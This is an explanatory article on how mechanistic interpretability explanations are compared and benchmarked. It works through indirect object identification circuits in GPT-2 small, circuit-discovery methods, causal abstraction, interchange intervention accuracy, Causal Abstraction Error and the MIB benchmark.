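# Shared benchmarks for comparing interpretability explanations

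## What makes two explanations of the same model behaviour hard to compare?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, examine and alter the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. The resulting mechanistic explanations are claims about which internal parts or variables of the network produce a behaviour, and how. Researchers have many methods for producing these explanations but no agreed way to tell which explanation is better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute part of this problem to granularity, the size of the units an explanation uses. Some researchers explain a behaviour in terms of whole blocks of the network, while others explain the same behaviour in terms of single neurons or learned features, and the checks that suit one kind of unit do not work for the others.

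Other areas of machine learning usually make results comparable with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that everybody uses. Looking at several explanations of one behaviour helps show what a benchmark for explanations would have to specify, but first we need to describe some of the model's parts.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, a running record at each token position which all later parts of the network read from and add to. The network is a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also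 known as a feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some normalisation steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

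An attention block adds together the outputs of attention heads that run in parallel. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each head into two units. One determines how much the head "attends" to each earlier position, meaning how much weight it gives that position, and the other determines what the head copies from there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is the field's standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

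Each block only adds to the stream, so the input to any head is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw a connection, or edge, from each component to every later one, and change the output passed along one edge while all other recipients still get the original.

Activations are the numbers that these components produce on a particular input. A single number in an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction, dimension or other part of an activation vector treated as one unit of meaning. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry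 out a task.

Researchers test claims about any of these units by activation patching. They run the network, replace some of its activations, and observe how the output changes. They can replace the activations with zeros or with an average over many inputs, and both methods are called ablation. They can also use the values the network computes on a counterfactual input (a changed version of the original sentence), which is called an interchange intervention.

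### One behaviour, four explanations

The field's most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

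Their explanation is a set of 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two smaller classes detect the repetition in another way. Backup Name Movers take over only when the experimenter disables the regular ones, and Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right answer.

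A second explanation is a graph produced by ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). ACDC works backwards from the output to the input. At each edge, it replaces the activation with the one from a counterfactual sentence containing three unrelated names, and it deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. One threshold left a graph over nine heads, all among the 26, and a much lower threshold left 443 edges. The researchers also translated the 26 heads into edges by hand, which gave 1,041 edges.

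A third explanation uses features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) labels each sentence with three attributes (the indirect object, the subject, and which of the two comes first) and uses these labels to build a dictionary of directions. An activation is then roughly a sum of directions, such as the one for "the subject is John" plus the one for "the indirect object comes first". Swapping one direction for another changes the model's answer as expected from their labels.

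Wang and colleagues state the last explanation as an algorithm, without mentioning any part of the network. The proposed algorithm finds all the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the name that is left. Its causal variables, the quantities it computes along the way, include the identity of the repeated name.

| Explanation | Unit | Size | Sentences studied | What an experimenter can alter |
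|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of heads | attention head | 26 of 144 heads | 15 templates | whole heads |
| Graph | edge | 443 or 1,041 of about 32,900 edges | 50 sentences from one template | what one component passes to another |
| Features | direction in a vector | three attributes, a direction per value | both orders of the names | one part of a vector, leaving the rest |
| Algorithm | step | three steps | any sentence with names, as worded | the result of a step |

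The entries in the size column are hard to compare because they depend on what is counted. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one position. Counted in edges, the same circuit is about 3% of the graph. None of these figures can be converted into "three steps", so a rule that rewards the smaller explanation must first specify what to count.

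The last column causes more trouble because the three explanations cover different experiments. The list of heads can be used to predict what happens when somebody switches off a head, but not what happens when somebody changes half of a head's output. The feature account covers the second experiment. The algorithm can't be used to predict the result of any experiment inside the network until its author specifies which activations hold "the repeated name".

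### Disagreement or difference of level

Two explanations contradict each other when they imply different outputs for the same intervention. They describe one mechanism at two levels when the finer units can be grouped into the coarser ones so that every intervention on the coarser units has the same result under both explanations. The theory of causal abstraction defines this relation precisely. The literature on indirect object identification (IOI) has examples of both relations, including one case where they occur together.

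Wang and colleagues found that S-Inhibition Heads pass on signals for which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The position signal had the larger effect, but they left open how the network encodes it, a question that *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) answered.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports three features in layer 5 that respond to a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after the word "and". In a follow-up experiment that didn't use an autoencoder, the researchers replaced the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 5 and 6, at the second "John", with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed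 only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. This describes the same mechanism as the original wording, "information about the position", in more detail. However, it refutes the reading of "position" as the place in the sentence or the distance between the two Johns, which predicts the opposite result.

Explanations are also harder to compare when the scope of inputs changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted the words "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm, which removes repeated names, has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", with an average difference of 2.12, compared with 3.48 on ordinary sentences.

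Nainani and colleagues then ran the 26-head circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, and it scored 2.72, better than the whole model. With a third "Mary" in the text, the circuit scored 3.17 and the model 1.23. The test itself causes this advantage. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the heads that detect repetition, so ablating all other paths removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too, and the circuit can suppress only John. When they searched for new circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra edges from the added words. The edges overlapped with those of the original circuit by 92% and 85%.

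On these sentences, the algorithm fails, the graph needs additions, and the list of heads needs no change. All three assessments are correct. But the list holds up because it is the weakest claim of the three, which is a poor reason to rank it first. A benchmark that tested only whether an explanation carries over to new sentences would rank it first for that reason.

### Explanations, methods and metrics

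A benchmark can rank three different things, and papers often shift between them. The first is a single explanation, usually scored on faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces what the network does, including under intervention. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the 26 heads in their circuit and found that the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

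Ranking the methods that produce explanations requires many explanations from each method. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older techniques by how well each recovered previously published circuits. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can mask, and HISP scores each component with a gradient-based estimate of its importance. In the IOI scores below, 1 means that a method separates the published edges perfectly from the rest, and 0.5 is chance. The researchers ran the methods to preserve either the logit difference or the whole output distribution. They measured changes in the distribution by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

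| What the method preserves | Replacement activations | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | counterfactual | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | counterfactual | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Output distribution | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | zeros | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC scores highest in the first row and HISP in the other three. Conmy and colleagues preferred the first row because a method can push the logit difference above the model's own, and the resulting circuit then no longer describes the model. Still, the ranking of the methods depends on a choice unrelated to the network. The scoring also uses an earlier explanation as the correct answer. At the low threshold, ACDC returned some heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, and each one counts as an error even if GPT-2 small uses it. Mueller, Geiger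 and colleagues (2025) state in *MIB*, a benchmark with public leaderboards, that their circuit metrics compare discovery methods, not individual circuits.

Ranking metrics requires cases where the right answer is known. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used tiny transformers compiled directly from a short program. Even there, the right circuit depended on the test. In one model, an edge carries information about token positions that the program needs but that never varies between inputs. The edge counts as part of the circuit if the test replaces its value with zeros, which destroys the information, but not if the test uses the value from another input, which is identical. Earlier work had run the circuit-finding methods with values from other inputs but judged the results against the circuit defined by zeros, and the methods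 had appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### When every paper sets its own test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation test of a circuit: how fine-grained to make the graph, whether to alter nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace them with, which token positions to alter, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. They reviewed seven well-known papers and found that no two used the same combination.

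These differences affect the scores reported for the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues report 87%, and Nainani and colleagues get 89.5% on 200 fresh sentences. The edge version that Conmy and colleagues built reaches a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified token positions, arguably the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median rose well above 100%. Ablating with counterfactual values gave lower scores than ablating with averages. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gives a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, partly because a few sentences score in the tens of thousands of percent.

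Some of this is noise, but some of it arises because the task itself changes. An average over sentences with three unrelated names still contains the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested against that average only has to pick the right name. A circuit tested against zeros also has to work out that a name should come next. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if a counterfactual input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

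Even the behaviour under study differs between papers. GPT-2 small solves the indirect object identification (IOI) task 99.3% of the time if success means ranking the correct name above the other name in the prompt. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its answer and measured 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

Results about features are even harder to compare with results about heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also uses IOI, but in a different model, Pythia-410M, and its score is the number of features that the researchers had to patch to bring the output within a given KL divergence of a target. This took fewer sparse features than principal components, which are a standard statistical decomposition of the same vectors. The test is a fair comparison of two ways to decompose a vector, but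 it can't rank either of them against a list of 26 heads with a faithfulness of 87%.

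## How can an explanation be tested against a network described at a finer level?

To test the three-step algorithm for indirect object identification against GPT-2 small, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to each step and what result would count as agreement. The theory of causal abstraction covers both. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defined the version now widely used, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into an experiment on neural networks.

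### Two causal models and the maps between them

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, with a variable for each quantity it computes along the way.

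Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm takes four bits, $A_1$ to $A_4$. It sets $B_1$ to 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and to 0 otherwise, sets $B_2$ in the same way from $A_3$ and $A_4$, and outputs $C = 1$ if $B_1 = B_2$. The network has 13 numbers: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Two units in its first hidden layer compute

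$$H_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

The units $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both 0 when the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, and exactly one of the units is 1 when the inputs differ. Units $H_3$ and $H_4$ do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$.

The alignment map first assigns network variables to algorithm variables. $B_1$ corresponds to the pair $(H_1, H_2)$, $B_2$ to $(H_3, H_4)$, and $C$ to the output. A second map then translates the network's values into the algorithm's, setting $B_1$ to 1 if $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equal, and $C$ to 1 if the output is 0 or less. This map usually loses information. For example, $(H_1, H_2) = (1,0)$ and $(H_1, H_2) = (0,1)$ both translate to $B_1 = 0$.

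Now suppose the input is 0, 0, 1, 0. The algorithm computes $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$. An experimenter sets $H_1, H_2$ to $(1,0)$, lets the network finish, and translates its output, which gives $C = 1$. The experimenter can also translate the intervention first, which turns it into "set $B_1$ to 0", and run the algorithm. Now $B_1 = B_2 = 0$, and again $C = 1$. Causal abstraction holds when these two routes lead to the same place for every intervention $\mu$ that the maps cover:

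$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_{\mu}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(\mu)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{\mu}$ stands for the values of the network's variables after the intervention, $\tau$ translates values, $\omega$ translates interventions, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (the algorithm).

Beckers and Halpern developed their definition by criticising a looser one that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. Under the looser definition, the researcher could choose $\omega$ independently of $\tau$, and the models only had to agree for a particular probability distribution over inputs. Beckers and Halpern showed that either freedom can make two significantly different models count as equivalent. In their stricter definitions, the models have to agree on every input, and $\tau$ determines $\omega$. The strictest one, constructive abstraction, also requires a separate group of low-level variables for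 each high-level variable. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) expresses this as a partition of the low-level variables into $n+1$ groups, one for each of the $n$ high-level variables and one for the remaining low-level variables.

The definition covers only the interventions the researcher allows. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model has only each group's vote total. These totals are an acceptable abstraction if experimenters may decide only which campaign advertisements run. But if they may also change a single voter's vote, it isn't clear which high-level intervention that should correspond to.

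Other definitions of abstraction remain in use. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no consensus on which definition suits which situation. They propose a stronger one that requires each equation of the high-level model to match a specific piece of the low-level model, whereas constructive abstraction compares only the effects of interventions.

### Interchange interventions

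A real network has too many possible activation values to check them all, and most combinations of values never occur. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore use interchange interventions, which replace activations in one run with activations from another real run. In their example, a network adds three single-digit numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at a location $L_1$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The experimenter then repeats this run but replaces the activations at $L_1$ with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If $L_1$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$.

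If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and does so again when the test is repeated at the location that holds $z$, the hypothesis is a constructive abstraction of the network. With 1,000 possible inputs, this means testing a million ordered pairs at each location.

Passing the interchange test is stronger evidence than a successful probe (a small classifier trained to read a quantity off the activations), because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In the addition network, $L_1$ might well correlate with $z$, and a probe would then find $z$ there. The interchange test would still show that the output doesn't depend on any information about $z$ at $L_1$.

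Mueller and colleagues use the same test in MIB for two-digit addition. Their high-level model has a variable for each digit of the two numbers and a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more. The base input is 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1 and the high-level model outputs 42. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0 because 0 + 7 = 7. Using this carry in the base run leaves the ones digit at 2 but makes the tens digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the output becomes 32.

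In the network, the experimenter takes the features that supposedly hold the carry, from the residual stream at the second number, and replaces their values in the 17 + 25 run with those from the 30 + 47 run. The carry hypothesis predicts 32, and other answers would point to other contents:

| Network's answer | What the replaced features would then seem to hold |
|---|---|
| 32 | the carry and nothing else that matters |
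| 42 | nothing that affects the answer |
| 37 | the carry and the ones digit of the answer |
| 77 | the whole answer to 30 + 47 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a set $D$ of base inputs $b$ and counterfactual inputs $c$, a high-level variable $X$ and its aligned features $\Pi_X$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(c)}(b)\,\right].$$

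To intervene on a feature, the experimenter uses an invertible function to rewrite an activation vector in new coordinates, replaces some of the coordinates, and applies the inverse function to get an ordinary activation vector back. This works for features of almost any size, including whole vectors, single neurons and directions, so IIA can compare them on the same high-level variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reverses the procedure by training a network until its interchange interventions match a chosen high-level model.

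The meaning of an IIA score depends on the pairs of inputs. In random pairs of additions, both inputs have the same carry about half the time, and the expected answer is then the ordinary answer, so features that do nothing would score about 50%. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose half of their pairs so that the expected answer always changes. One such pair is 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, where the expected answer is 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so features that hold the whole answer would pass as easily as features that hold only the carry. The pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 separates the two possibilities, and a good test set needs both kinds of pair. Mueller and colleagues also discard every pair in which the model gets either input wrong, so their IIA scores apply only to cases the model can solve.

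### What a perfect IIA score leaves open

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even a perfect IIA score does not establish causal abstraction, because IIA compares only the final outputs. Suppose an explanation of addition has one variable for the sum of the ones digits and another for the carry, which depends on that sum. A researcher who replaces the sum can see whether the final answer changes correctly, but IIA does not check whether the activations aligned with the carry also changed.

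Measuring IIA also doesn't involve intervening on the rest of the network. The score stays perfect even if a second group of activations affects the answer under conditions that the test pairs never create. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small are an example. Circuit researchers test the rest of the network by ablating it, but that doesn't establish what the heads inside the circuit compute.

### Causal Abstraction Error

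Méloux and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in a measure they call Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It starts from a single experiment, with an intervention $\nu$ on the high-level model and a matching intervention $\mu$ on the low-level system:

$$e(\nu,\mu) = D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\nu}(Y),\ \tau_Y(\mathcal{N}_{\mu})\big)$$

$Y$ is the set of high-level variables to compare, which may include intermediate ones, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as squared error. CAE is the average of $e$ over many experiments (and over the system's random noise, if it has any). Méloux and colleagues sample the experiments in two directions:

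$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\,:\,\tau(\mu)=\nu}\,[\,e(\nu,\mu)\,], \qquad \mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,[\,e(\tau(\mu),\mu)\,]$$

In the top-down version, the experimenter picks a random number of high-level variables and assigns them random values. For each value, the experimenter picks one of the low-level states that translate to it. In the four-bit example, "set $B_1$ to 0" might become $(1,0)$ on one draw and $(0,1)$ on the next. The bottom-up version starts with random low-level values and translates them upwards. An explanation with zero error in one version has zero error in the other, but an imperfect explanation can score differently in the two.

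Méloux and colleagues test the unmapped variables by assigning them all to a dummy variable that has no equation in the high-level model. Whenever the random draw includes the dummy, the experimenter overwrites the unmapped variables with noise. This doesn't change the high-level model, so any change in the translated output adds to the error.

For this test, the researcher must also decide which unmapped parts of the network are irrelevant and which carry out a step of the algorithm in more detail. In the four-bit network, no algorithm variable corresponds to the second hidden layer, but everything the network computes passes through it. Overwriting that layer with noise would ruin the output even though the explanation is correct. In their circuit simulations, Méloux and colleagues label such parts "internal" and exempt them. A careless or self-serving choice of internal parts would exempt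 parts that the test should disturb.

CAE also requires more knowledge than IIA, because top-down sampling requires the researcher to know all the low-level states that count as "carry = 0". That's easy for a simulated circuit, where any voltage between −0.5 and 0.5 means 0. Nobody has such a list for a language model's activation vectors, and IIA avoids the problem by copying a vector from a real run.

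One property of CAE bears directly on granularity. Suppose a circuit abstracts a network and an algorithm abstracts the circuit. Méloux and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{CAE}(\text{network},\text{algorithm}) \le \mathrm{CAE}(\text{network},\text{circuit}) + \mathrm{CAE}(\text{circuit},\text{algorithm}).$$

If the two steps have errors of 0.05 and 0.03, the algorithm's error against the network is at most 0.08. The proof assumes that $D$ is the total variation distance between probability distributions and that the interventions sampled at the three levels correspond. Under those conditions, a researcher could test a coarse explanation against a finer one that somebody else has already tested against the network.

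### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten systems to find out which measures work. Each system has a detailed simulation, an accepted high-level explanation, a hand-made map between the two, and one or more deliberately broken versions.

| System | Detailed description | Accepted explanation | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | wrong exponent on temperature |
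| Predators and prey | individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | prey reproduction rate 1.5 times too high |
| Heat, one dimension | 1,000 diffusing particles | heat equation | diffusion set to zero |
| Heat, two dimensions | 16 × 16 lattice of springs | heat equation | ten times too much diffusion |
| Magnet | atoms with spins | Ising model | coupling doubled |
| Compiled transformer | network weights | program that ranks tokens | ranks reversed |
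| Gene network | genes in six cells of a fly embryo | a signal in one cell activates a gene in its neighbours | map points to the wrong cells |
| Logic circuit | wires of a two-bit adder | arithmetic on whole numbers | carry inverted, with a later step compensating |
| Transistor circuit | voltages | logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or instructions | one bit of a register stuck at 0 |

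The transformer comes from Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues that translates programs in a small language called RASP into exact transformer weights. Unlike a network produced by ordinary training, a Tracr network has a known algorithm, which is the program that was compiled. The program here gives each token its rank, meaning the number of smaller tokens in the sequence, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1.

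Méloux and colleagues applied more than thirty metrics to these systems. Observational metrics compare ordinary outputs, for instance by squared error. Functional metrics compare how the output responds to changes in the input. Information-theoretic and representational metrics, which include probing, compare what information the two models contain. Causal metrics compare the effects of interventions. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and required each metric to score a valid explanation at most 0.10 and a broken one at least 0.15.

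The metrics based on causal abstraction separated valid from broken explanations best and applied to the widest range of systems. Several others, including the information bottleneck and Sobol indices (which measure how much each input contributes to the variation in the output), gave high errors even to valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues attribute part of the problem with Sobol indices to too few samples. They also chose the two thresholds after looking at the scores on the same systems, so the classification results probably make the best metrics look slightly better than they are.

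The benchmark provides less evidence about neural networks than its breadth suggests. The compiled transformer is the only neural network in it, and the explanation has variables only for the input tokens and output ranks, so this system doesn't test a claim about internal mechanism. The gas, the animals, the magnet and the processor have similar limits because their simulators already report temperature, population or register contents, and the map passes these numbers along unchanged.

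The gas is still useful as an example of CAE ranking two explanations of one system. Ideal gas particles have no volume and don't attract each other, while the Van der Waals equation corrects for both. As the simulated gas gets denser, the error of the ideal gas law rises steadily, and the Van der Waals equation stays below 0.05 for much longer. In a thin gas, where both laws hold well, the order depends on which quantity the laws have to predict:

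| Predicted quantity | CAE of ideal gas law | CAE of Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Each figure rests on ten samples, so these gaps may be noise. A leaderboard would print a ranking all the same.

### Six explanations broken on purpose

Many of the broken versions in the main benchmark give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, so simple metrics can detect them. Méloux and colleagues therefore built six small experiments in which the explanation gives the right output on ordinary inputs and fails only under certain interventions. They ran each metric 100 times on a valid and a broken version and counted a failure as detected if the scores differed significantly. In the table, "partial CAE" means CAE without the test of unmapped variables.

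| Failure | What the system does | What the explanation has | IIA, as reported | Partial CAE | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | a resource $r$ multiplies the final number of prey by $1 + \gamma r$ | only the starting populations matter | missed | missed | detected |
| Backup path | $y = m$ OR ($a$ XOR $b$) | $y = m$; $a$ and $b$ do nothing | missed | missed | detected |
| Wrong intermediate value | $m = 2x$, $z = m + 3$ | $m = 3x$, $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$ | missed | detected | detected |
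| Spurious mediator | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 3x + 2$ | $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ | detected | detected | detected |
| Unreachable states | $m$ is only ever 0 or 2; output is 1 if $m \ge 2$ | output is 1 if $m \ge 1$ | detected | detected | detected |
| Wrong causal direction | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ | $y = 3x + 2$, without $m$ | missed | detected | detected |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric detected the failures consistently. The main evidence that unmapped variables should be tested comes from the hidden confounder and the backup path. Most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped variables to disturb, so full and partial CAE give the same result on them. The gene network is an exception. The logic circuit may be another, since Méloux and colleagues describe it as having unmapped variables in one place and none in another.

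The wrong intermediate value shows how IIA and CAE differ. With $x = 2$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the counterfactual, $m$ changes from 4 to 10 in the system and from 6 to 15 in the explanation, and $z$ becomes 13 in both. Each model receives its own version of $m$, so IIA can't reveal the discrepancy. For CAE, the experimenter gives both models the same value. With $m = 10$, the system's $z$ is 13 and the explanation's is about 9.7.

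Whether this is a real error depends on the map between values. If a value of $m$ in the system translates to $1.5m$ in the explanation, every equation matches and the explanation is valid. It counts as broken only because Méloux and colleagues require the numbers to stay the same. That requirement is fair for voltages or populations, but the features of a trained network have no units, so IIA's tolerance seems partly justified for them.

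The IIA results for two of the other experiments don't match Méloux and colleagues' description of the metric. An interchange intervention copies a value that some real input produced. In the unreachable-states experiment, the system and the explanation differ only at $m = 1$, which no input produces, so IIA should miss this failure. In the wrong-direction experiment, replacing $m$ changes $y$ in the system but not in the explanation, so IIA should detect the failure. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite for both. Either their implementation differs from the description or the write-up mixes up the experiments, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on IIA's score in those two rows. The misses on the confounder, the backup path and the intermediate value all follow from the definition.

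Researchers could also disagree about whether the unreachable-states explanation is wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to interventions that reflect what happens in the model on actual inputs, so a mistake about a value that never occurs does not count against an explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider an explanation with such a mistake invalid. Their stricter standard has the advantage that an explanation that holds for unreachable values also covers experiments that push a network outside its normal range. However, a network's behaviour at activations it never produces may have no simple explanation, and the stricter standard would then penalise an otherwise good explanation for something irrelevant to the task.

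The detection criterion also makes the job easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers could compare a broken explanation's scores with those of a valid one. Someone with a single explanation of a trained language model has no valid version for comparison and has to judge from the score alone.

### Rare errors need more tests

For most systems, 30 random interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation nearly every time. The number depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of interventions, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss the failure is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs

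$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That is 5 tests for an error on half of all cases, 29 for an error on 10%, and 299 for an error on 1%.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose an explanation of two-digit addition sets the carry to 1 when the ones digits add up to *more than* 10, although the network also carries at 10. This carry is wrong only when the ones digits of the counterfactual input add up to exactly 10, which is true of 9 out of 100 combinations. A test would need 32 random interchange interventions to have a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

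Méloux and colleagues used Tracr to check the relationship. They compiled the ranking program into transformers for sequences of 2 to 15 tokens and paired each network with an explanation that gives the first token the highest rank whenever it should have the lowest. This error occurs in one in $\ell$ random sequences of length $\ell$. They calculated that detecting it with 95% power would take about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, and the measured numbers were close to this. Longer sequences also required larger transformers, but the calculation uses only the rarity of the error, so the close fit suggests that network size made little difference.

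Even if a test catches a rare error, the verdict may not change, because CAE is an average. If every mismatch counts as 1 and every match as 0, an explanation that fails on 1% of interventions has a CAE of about 0.01, far below the 0.10 that Méloux and colleagues accept for a valid one. Fabio Zennaro and colleagues, whose measures CAE builds on, use the worst case instead of the average, so a single failure is enough to reject an explanation. However, the worst case is much harder to estimate from samples.

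### Contrived maps and other limits

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that others could dispute their choice of systems, valid explanations, broken versions and interventions. They suggest that future versions include systems contributed by other researchers and possibly blind evaluation. All their high-level models are deterministic, so the results don't cover explanations that involve chance.

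They also state that CAE evaluates a system, an explanation and a map together, and that it can't prevent someone from passing by making the map complicated enough. A proof shows that almost any algorithm can be made to fit if the map is unrestricted. They list three partial safeguards: each low-level variable may belong to only one high-level variable, the test disturbs unmapped variables, and the interventions change several variables at once.

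A variation on the four-bit network passes all three. Its hidden layer only copies the four inputs, and its output unit does all the computation. The researcher aligns $B_1$ with the copies of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and maps them to 1 if they are equal. Every intervention on $B_1$ then has the right effect, no variable belongs to two groups, nothing is unmapped, and the error is zero. Yet the hidden layer only stores the inputs, and the comparison attributed to it is made by the researcher's map. Méloux and colleagues leave open which valid abstractions are also good explanations, and think no measure of consistency can settle the question.

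## How do existing benchmarks score circuits?

Scoring a circuit is easier than testing an algorithm, because a circuit specifies which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. The researcher doesn't need an alignment map, and only has to run those parts alone and check whether they reproduce the network's behaviour.

Researchers first compared circuit-finding methods by measuring overlap with a published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured faithfulness instead. Mueller and colleagues based the circuit track of MIB on faithfulness tests and standardized many of the choices that had varied between papers.

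### Tasks, models and test sets

MIB has four tasks. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), and the second is addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The third is multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), where the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for that colour with four options, so the model only has to find the right letter. The fourth is ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

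The four main models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues kept only the model-task pairs where the model answers at least 75% of prompts correctly. That leaves twelve pairs if addition and subtraction count as separate tasks.

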